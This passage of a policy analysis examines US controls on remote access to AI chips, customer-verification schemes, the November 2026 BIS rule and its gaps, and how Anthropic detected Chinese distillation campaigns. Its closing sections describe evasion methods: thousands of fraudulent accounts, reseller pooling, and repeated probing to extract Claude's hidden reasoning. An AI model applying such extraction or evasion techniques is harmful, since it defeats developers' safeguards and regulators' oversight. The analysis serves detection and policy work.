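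A government that wanted to know what Alibaba was running could hardly rely on telemetry collected by Megaspeed, which Alibaba reportedly financed. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem because an auditor would own it, but the auditor would need access to the building and probably someone on site continuously. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes building the safeguard into the hardware, which would give more confidence that a report came from the right machine.

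Data center operators can choose to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that combines telemetry from many machines. It can help a cooperative operator keep track of its chips, but because installation is voluntary, it offers little protection against an operator that wants to hide a customer.

Location checks use a signal's travel time to work out the farthest away a chip could be. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server and cannot be in mainland China. The chip has to sign its response with a key that only it holds, or another machine could respond in its place.

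Such a check could expose smuggling, but it would not identify remote users. INF Tech's chips would have correctly reported their location as Jakarta while their user was in Shanghai. Rahman and Tajdari similarly argue that registers of chips and their locations are of limited use to a regulator that does not know what the chips are doing.

### A know-your-customer check, stage by stage

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the most detailed early proposal for identifying these users. The scheme would apply only to customers above a compute threshold. Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary in Megaspeed's records, is a useful test of how each stage might work.

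The provider would first collect Apex's proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and owners. Apex would also explain in general terms what it wanted the chips for and identify anyone it planned to sublet them to.

Next, the provider would verify these details against government registers in its own country and abroad. This would confirm that Apex is a real company in Singapore but would not reveal whom it serves, because a company set up to hide someone else can have genuine papers.

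The check on beneficial ownership is meant to close this gap. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. That definition suits money laundering cases, where investigators want to find an individual. It is less suitable for export controls, because they may depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a large listed company may have no individual owner with 25 percent. The provider would have to trace Apex's ownership up to Alibaba, regardless of who owns Alibaba's shares.

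The provider would then assign the customer to a risk tier. Egan and Heim's warning signs include being on a US blacklist, having directors or owners with strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding and unusually large requests for compute. Apex's recorded deposit of $2.12 billion would have justified questions about where a little-known Singapore company got the money. Many legitimate businesses also have Chinese directors or investors, so when the signs are weaker, the provider would do better to ask for more documents than to refuse the customer.

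The provider would continue monitoring after the customer signed up. Heim and Egan suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the compute threshold, and cutting off access at the threshold if the identity check is incomplete. The provider would also watch for use that does not match the stated purpose, for example when a company that said it would run a chatbot appears to be training a model. Their warning signs also include large data transfers to a country of concern, though tracking transfers would not have detected the Chinese engineers who carried their training data to Malaysia on hard drives.

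Providers would report high-risk customers to the government and keep records on the others. A more modest proposal by Heim and Egan may be more useful for measuring dependence. They recommended that the Commerce Department ask American providers every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted. These totals would show trends that reports on individual suspects miss, but only if providers counted Apex's compute under China and not Singapore.

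Finally, someone has to audit the provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones, and compares targeted requests for verification to selective tax audits. An auditor could also compare a provider's installed capacity with the hours it has billed. A large gap would suggest idle machines or a customer missing from the records.

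### Where the scheme is weakest

A shell company can satisfy every request for documents while concealing who controls it. More thorough checks, such as the background reports banks commission on high-risk clients, help but take time and money. The provider also depends on foreign company registers, some of which may contain little information about ownership.

If a provider sells through a reseller, it can require the reseller to check its own customers, but it then relies on the reseller's honesty and records. Even a provider that had traced Apex to Alibaba could only ask whether Alibaba's own cloud customers were using the chips, and it would have no obvious way to check the answer.

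A customer can also split its work among several providers, so that each sees a total below the threshold. Heim and Egan propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without showing each other their full lists. It can match only the names it is given, so it would miss a developer that signed up through a different company at each provider. Egan and Heim note that American antitrust law may restrict how competitors exchange customer information.

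Splitting a single training run across distant data centers is harder than splitting a bank deposit, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But a developer could still run successive stages of training at different providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends recording how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it does in total. A cluster large enough for frontier training would then stand out even if the customer left after two weeks.

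### What banks' experience suggests

American banks have had similar duties since the 1970s. They must identify customers and their beneficial owners, look more closely at risky customers and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. More customers then evaded reporting, some by splitting their cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting limit.

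Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. Identity checks account for only part of this spending. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services.

Egan and Heim give no error rate for bank checks, either for criminals who pass them or for honest customers who fail them, so the spending does not show that the checks work well. The history of enforcement is more informative. It suggests that providers will do little until someone penalizes them, and that some customers will then adapt.

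Checking compute customers should cost much less in total than checking bank customers, because banks have millions of account holders, while few companies rent thousands of AI chips. This would remain true even if the threshold were low enough to catch Kimi K2.5. At 40 percent utilization, its estimated training compute equals about 4 million H100 hours, or $20 million at Heim and Egan's price. A provider can afford to investigate customers who spend that much. But a bank can follow money from one account to another, whereas a compute provider has no comparable trail once a customer lets someone else use the machines it rents.

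### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule was meant to carry out an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to keep foreign hackers from using American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report the training of large AI models.

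The Department of Commerce's proposed rule would have required American providers to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and to identify the beneficial owners of each account. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that the proposal also covered resellers. Under the proposed text, American providers would have had to make their foreign resellers keep the same records and carry out the same checks.

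A provider would also have had to tell the government when it learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large model that could help hackers. The report would have included the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's security practices. The government could then have ordered the provider to close a dangerous customer's account or refuse to open one.

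The proposal relied for its legal basis on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) invoked the act for the order on AI. Allison and Triolo thought the wide use of emergency powers might lead to a court challenge. They also pointed out that providers would probably have to rely on customers for some of the information, such as their history of security breaches.

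Industry resistance had stalled an earlier attempt to write such rules in 2021. This time, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, shared the goal but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to demand documents even from Americans to establish that they were not foreign. It also argued that the reports could conflict with privacy law.

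Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* supported the identity checks but advised against requiring the reports on AI training until allied countries had agreed to similar rules. Customers can avoid any purely American scheme by moving to providers elsewhere.

The proposal would have revealed little about the rentals that reporters later uncovered. INF Tech, Alibaba and Tencent used operators in Indonesia, Singapore and Japan. The rule would have covered those operators only if they resold an American provider's services. The order on AI had also set an initial reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about one seventeenth of that, and even GPT-5's estimated total is below the threshold.

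The identity checks could have helped reveal Chinese customers of American clouds. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, written by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The arrangement became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The proposed rule would have required Amazon to identify the university, although the government might still have needed a reason to ask for the record.

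In January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. Cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers in spring 2026, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. The November 2026 rule instead required chip suppliers to ask about the customers of foreign data centers (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

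## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers of chips and servers to find out who will rent them. For example, before a supplier ships Nvidia chips to a data center in Japan, it has to ask whether Chinese companies will use them remotely. If those companies will use more than a set amount, the supplier needs a license from BIS. The draft of January 2024 would instead have required American cloud providers to identify their customers.

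The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the text as an interim final rule, which applies immediately although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS has to enforce the rule, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI under a recent executive order.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, takes BIS's wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue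 the rule.

### What section 744.24 covers

The core of the rule is section 744.24, a new part of the EAR. It applies to advanced data center chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not to separate high-bandwidth memory. A supplier needs a license to send these items to a data center in any foreign country if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR), such as Russia and Iran, and to companies from Macau, which the rule names separately.

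BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 of the newer B200s or five racks with 72 B200s each.

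According to WilmerHale, the count includes all the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, so ten Chinese startups with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. The count also covers "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two buildings that it runs as a single cloud.

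A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so Alibaba's subsidiary Apex counts. The section also applies to computing that a data center provides "for" a Chinese company through someone else. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it has reason to know that a non-Chinese customer will train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A broad reading could cover an AI company that runs its model in a foreign data center and sells access to Chinese businesses, even if no Chinese company rents a chip there.

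Jones Day explains that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier can therefore need a license even if it has not seen a contract with ByteDance.

The license requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If an operator buys servers for European customers and later wants to rent them to ByteDance, it needs a license once the total exceeds the threshold, even if it did not import the servers. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, although the chips do not move. A supplier that ships chips without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement. American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt.

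BIS will judge each application for such a license on its merits. But under a rule it published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, it presumes that it will refuse licenses to export chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even those located outside China. So in principle, a Chinese developer has a better chance of approval if it rents chips from a foreign operator than if it buys them for its own foreign data center.

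A data center may supply any amount of computing power without a license for "commercial recommender systems", which select products or videos for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could use this exclusion for the system that chooses TikTok videos. But the chips must serve such systems exclusively, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exclusion does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. Someone would therefore have to check what the chips are doing. The main rule does not require this check because it limits access to computing power whether the customer trains models or runs them.

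Data centers that were already supplying more than the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying is not enough, so an operator that applies in January needs BIS to decide within weeks. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift. It is also unclear whether an operator that continues an old contract breaks the law or only risks losing future supplies.

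### How much training the threshold allows

The threshold is easier to judge as an amount of training. With the formula for rented compute from the previous section and 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s running for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, provide

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about 40 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and 3.5 percent of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. At the same rate, training Kimi K2.5 would take about seven and a half months, and training GPT-5 would take seven years. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could finish in about half the time if it achieved the same utilization.

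A developer therefore cannot train a model as large as GPT-5 below the threshold in any useful time. It could train one the size of Kimi K2.5, but slowly, and failed runs and experiments would add to the time. Post-training fits below the threshold more easily. A developer could pretrain a model in China and then post-train it for months on 700 H100s abroad.

A developer could stay below the threshold while renting 2,800 H100s, by taking 700 from each of four unrelated operators, because the threshold would apply to each data center separately. Training one model across all four sites at once would be difficult, and connecting them might make them "linked". The developer could more easily divide its experiments, post-training and the running of finished models among the sites.

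The rentals reporters have uncovered are far larger. The table uses the ratings in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* and assumes that ByteDance's chips are B200s.

| Rental | Hardware | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 32 racks of Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 Blackwell chips | 1.3 billion | 108 |
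| Alibaba, through Megaspeed (delivery unconfirmed) | 615 GB300 racks | 2.4 billion | 199 |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repeals, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit. All four rentals exceed that higher limit too. BIS's lower limit mainly makes it harder for a developer to replace one large cluster with several small ones.

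### The 50 percent test

Some clusters below the new threshold may need a license under an older part of the EAR. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider located abroad. In the preamble to the new rule, it argues that "for" also covers chips that a Chinese company buys directly or indirectly, and data centers where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of total compute. The 50 percent test has no minimum size, so a data center with 400 H100s, about half the new threshold, would meet it if a single Chinese customer rented 300 of them.

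BIS says the section has always meant this and tells companies that violated it to report themselves. On that reading, some suppliers have been breaking the law since 2023 by equipping data centers for Chinese customers.

This is hard to accept for ordinary rentals, because BIS had earlier taken the opposite position. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Wiley infers that US export controls did not bar data centers from renting capacity to companies in restricted countries.

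In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers that providing chips to data centers to train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. If BIS had thought that every data center with a mainly Chinese user already needed a license, it could have said so then.

Others did not describe the rentals as illegal either. Paul Triolo said that companies in Southeast Asia could buy the chips "legally" and rent them to Chinese firms (Pak, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a step toward closing "loopholes", which suggests the earlier rules had allowed the practice (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*,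 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable" (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

BIS has a stronger case when a Chinese company effectively buys the machines. Apex's recorded deposit looks like an indirect purchase, and chips that Apex paid for are "for" Apex in an ordinary sense. It is much harder to argue that a chip an Indonesian company bought with its own money was "for" a customer who later rented it.

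Nvidia requires data center operators to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese companies, a condition that Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* dates to November. This condition limits Chinese customers' combined share, while the BIS test, as its preamble words it, is based on one main user. If three Chinese companies each rented 30 percent of a data center, the operator would break Nvidia's condition, but none of the three would be the primary user under the BIS test.

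Neither percentage limits the total amount of computing power. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, Chinese companies could rent 4,900 and still meet Nvidia's condition. Those chips would total about 78 million TPP, more than six times the threshold in section 744.24. An operator that now relies on Nvidia's condition could therefore need a BIS license for most of its Chinese business.

### Who learns the customers' names

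Note 3 to section 744.24 is the part of the rule that makes renters visible. It tells suppliers to obtain "sufficient information" about the data center's checks on its customers and to be able to give it to BIS. The information must include whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. If the data center's operator cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

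Under the new rule, Aivres would have needed a license for its sale to Indosat, because it knew that INF Tech would rent the chips. A supplier without such knowledge would have had to ask Indosat for its customer checks, whereas before the rule it could be better off not asking. A refusal by Indosat would have put the sale at risk, so operators that want American chips have a commercial reason to identify their customers.

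Note 3 also requires checks on ownership, not only on headquarters. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the preamble says the ownership question should stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a Chinese developer moved its headquarters to Singapore but its Chinese owners kept control, the checks should reveal this. Holland & Knight read the note as broadening the definition of the ultimate parent to consider control as well as ownership. The broader definition is a sensible response to companies like Apex, but suppliers may find it hard to apply to a startup with several Chinese investors and no clear parent.

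Most of this information does not go to BIS automatically.

| Information | Who has it | When BIS gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by foreign data centers | Operators and their suppliers | On request |
| Chip shipments to US-headquartered companies in five countries | Suppliers | Every month |
| Use for recommender systems | Suppliers | When they rely on the exclusion |
| Transactions that need a license | Applicants | With the application |
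| Past violations | The companies involved | If they report themselves or BIS investigates |

Under another part of the rule, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will reach prohibited users. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports them monthly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

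BIS could learn from these reports how many chips an American cloud company had installed in Malaysia, but not necessarily who rented them a year later. The reports leave out local operators such as Indosat, which were central to the known Chinese rentals. But those operators' suppliers need a license for each transaction, and BIS can ask about the data center's customers before deciding whether to grant one. BIS should therefore learn more about new clusters in these five countries than it could before.

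BIS will learn less about Japan, Australia and Europe. In those places, a supplier needs a license under section 744.24 only if it knows about restricted customers above the threshold, and it does not have to send regular reports. If Datasection had told its supplier that its large customer was Japanese, the supplier might have kept the answer on file and shipped the chips. BIS would have seen the answer only if it had asked for it.

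Even complete customer checks would leave out much of the information needed to estimate dependence. Note 3 covers who the customers are and who controls them. To apply the threshold, an operator also has to know how many chips the customers can use. How many hours they use the chips and which models they train would be found only in the operator's billing and technical records, if at all. BIS could ask for these details before it grants a license and could make regular reporting a condition of the license.

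The February deadline could produce the most complete picture of existing rentals. If every affected data center applied, BIS would have a list of the large clusters that Chinese companies rented abroad, with the operators' names and probably the number of chips. But BIS's claim about past violations gives some operators a reason not to apply. By applying, an operator whose main customer is Chinese would give BIS evidence that its supplier had needed a license years earlier. BIS would get better data if it promised not to use the applications to punish past rentals that were openly arranged, though it would give up some leverage over companies that knowingly bought chips for Chinese customers.

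### What remains out of reach

The rule's largest gap is for chips inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in a Texas data center has not left the country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* concludes that the section, as written, does not cover compute rented from an American facility. A Chinese developer could rent 10,000 chips there and the operator would not need a license under this section, although separate restrictions apply to blacklisted companies. American cloud companies may turn such customers away to avoid trouble with the government, but the new rule does not require the companies to identify them.

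The rule thus treats the same cloud company differently depending on where it puts its chips. If an American provider buys servers for Malaysia, its supplier can send monthly reports instead of getting a country license. If the provider then rents Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of chips located there, it needs a license under section 744.24. It could rent the same customers the same number of chips in the United States without that license.

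A Chinese company can also stay below 12 million TPP in data centers where other customers use most of the capacity. Neither the threshold nor the 50 percent test would then apply. This gap should matter more for post-training and serving users than for large pretraining runs, because developers can more easily split post-training and serving into smaller jobs.

For the rentals the rule does cover, BIS depends on companies outside its jurisdiction. A foreign operator could give its supplier a false customer list or add a Chinese customer after delivery. It might also withhold personal details because of local privacy law. The supplier has to resolve obvious doubts, but it cannot inspect every contract, and it profits from the sale. BIS can threaten to blacklist the operator or cut it off from future chips. That threat is serious for a cloud company that wants to keep growing, but weaker for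 a company set up to equip a single cluster for a single customer.

If BIS learns of a problem before the supplier does, it can inform the supplier that specified items for a particular recipient need a license. The supplier can then no longer claim that it did not know. The agency has also said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible responses listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system.

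Governments of the countries that host the data centers could provide an independent check. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Authorities could compare these figures with a supplier's sales records and the operator's reported capacity. A data center that drew much more power than its declared chips needed might have undeclared ones. But authorities could not tell from imports and power use whether the customers were Chinese. For that, Malaysia would also have to require a list of tenants and their ultimate parent companies.

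### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS gets its power to control exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that the rule seems to stretch this authority, because it regulates the service a foreign operator provides as well as the export of the chip. The firm says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, but does not conclude that the rule is unlawful.

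The license requirement for new shipments looks easiest to defend. A chip leaves the United States, and BIS restricts what the recipient may do with it, as it has long done for other sensitive goods. The requirement for existing data centers is harder to defend. When Indosat keeps renting servers it already owns to an existing customer, nothing crosses a border and no equipment changes hands. BIS can point out that its rules already cover a change of use within a foreign country, but a provider that continues an old contract has not made such a change.

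BIS's position is more awkward because it had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) attributes its passage partly to a perceived gap in BIS's authority. An opponent of the new rule could cite this history in court. BIS could answer that an agency may ask Congress to make a power explicit without admitting that it lacks the power.

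Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsored or cosponsored the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

Supporters of the bill see rented compute as the easiest way around the chip controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance" and says that the bill would clarify BIS's authority over chips hosted in the United States. That would address the gap left by the November rule. The institute adds that the government would need stricter customer checks to carry out the law. The bill alone would therefore not give providers a way to recognize a Chinese customer that uses a foreign subsidiary.

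American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says that this bill and a related one would probably hinder US adversaries but would also limit innovation and AI development in the United States. The extent of those limits would depend on whom BIS chose to regulate. If it exempted customers below 12 million TPP, few ordinary cloud users would notice. Without a threshold, providers might have to investigate even foreign customers who rent a single chip.

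The rule may still change. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described it in its original form on 3 December, and Jones Day's summary of 1 December mentions no amendment, granted license or lawsuit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. The comment period ends only 29 days before the February deadline for existing providers, so they may have to apply for licenses or drop their Chinese customers before they know whether BIS will revise the threshold or the way it counts linked data centers.

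## What model developers can see of their API customers

A Chinese company that queries an American model exposes more of its work than one that rents chips. A compute provider normally cannot read its customers' code or data, but a model has to process each request in readable form. The company that runs the model can therefore see each request and response, though identifying the customer is harder.

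A customer who signs up directly gives the developer a name, an email address and payment details. The developer also receives the IP address and time of each request, along with metadata such as which program sent it. It counts requests for billing and usually keeps prompts and answers for some time.

Anthropic does not sell Claude access to companies in China or their subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude has to go through someone else or give false details. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, by contrast, could sign agreements with Megaspeed in its own name.

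### What the developer loses

| Record | Sale through a cloud company | Sale through a reseller | No-retention contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and payment details | The cloud company has them | The reseller's only | Yes |
| IP address | The cloud company has it | Usually the reseller's | Yes |
| Volume and timing | Perhaps only totals | Yes, but several customers mixed together | Yes |
| Prompts and answers | Depends on the contract | Yes, but not who wrote them | Only while the model answers |

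Large cloud companies sell access to American models. They open the account and send the bill, so the model's developer may not know who the customer is. Anthropic found campaigns that used its API and other companies' clouds at the same time. Anthropic and those companies would have to compare records to see all of such a campaign.

Resellers often put many customers behind one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that an investigation into biological misuse found a single account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Some services that offer many models through one interface also hide their users' metadata automatically, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint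 warning by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI.

Companies with confidential material may negotiate a no-retention contract, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers once the model has responded. Automatic filters can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot search past exchanges for a pattern they notice later. Anthropic lists abuse of such contracts among the ways researchers tied to hostile states get around its controls.

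A laboratory can also obtain a model's outputs without querying it. Some resellers save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on conversations bought this way. The developer's records would show only the original users. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct querying.

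### Signs of distillation

Developers can rarely detect distillation from a single request. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might do. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Investigators look for a large volume of requests on a few subjects, a repeated structure, and content that would be useful for training a model.

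Developers can also detect coordination between accounts, for example if they share payment methods or send synchronized requests. The three agencies recommend watching for subscriptions that are used far more than their price would suggest and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

Requests for reasoning traces are another sign. A trace is the intermediate work a model writes before its final answer. It can contain information the answer leaves out, which makes it valuable training data, so developers usually hide it or show only a summary. Most customers have little use for the full text. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way of extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign.

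The number of requests an account sends is, by itself, a poor guide to whether it belongs to a coordinated campaign. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. A programmer using an automated coding tool could plausibly send that many. In another case, Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which would look normal for an individual user.

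Moonshot's requests would not have looked repetitive either because, according to Anthropic, they came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic could hardly have recognized this campaign without first noticing that the accounts were connected.

### From accounts to a company

Investigators have to group related accounts and then work out who controls them. Anthropic says it relied on IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

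The first step can go wrong when several customers share a reseller. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Anthropic also found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all of that pool's traffic to Alibaba would overstate Alibaba's use and understate that of the other two. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided shared traffic.

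The prompts can help with the second step, because some laboratories also used Claude for engineering work. SenseTime had it write distillation software and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop training environments. Such requests may contain the names of files, employees and unreleased models. These details could be the basis for Anthropic's statement that Alibaba used the collected answers for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, although Anthropic does not give its evidence. For estimating dependence, a request that reveals what the answers are for may be more useful than the total number of requests.

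### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of making more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It claimed high confidence in all three attributions.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payments, synchronized traffic, metadata that led to specific researchers |
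| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. But the evidence against DeepSeek is the most specific, because Anthropic says it traced the accounts to individual researchers there. Coordinated accounts with shared payments make it less likely that these researchers acted without the company's approval.

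Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests someone was managing the campaign closely. But any developer collecting Claude's answers would want the newest version, so the timing supports the attribution to MiniMax only in combination with the technical evidence.

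The post does not give the campaigns' start dates, so its totals cannot be converted into daily rates. It also does not give the number of accounts each company used, except that Moonshot had hundreds.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic published a second account on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It covers seven Chinese companies, and Anthropic again claims high confidence. Anthropic gives exchange counts for five of them, totalling about 190 million. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

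| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic does not say whether DeepSeek kept up that rate from May to July, but if it did, its total would be about 80 million.

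Anthropic's total for Alibaba depends on when it made the count. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes an earlier letter to two US senators, in which Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September count covers some of the same period, so the two cannot be added. Both can be correct only if Alibaba averaged more than 2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July, or if Anthropic found more of the May traffic after writing the letter.

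The increase from 16 million exchanges in February to 190 million in September doesn't mean that distillation grew twelvefold. In September, Anthropic examined more companies, had better detection tools, and counted a wider range of behavior.

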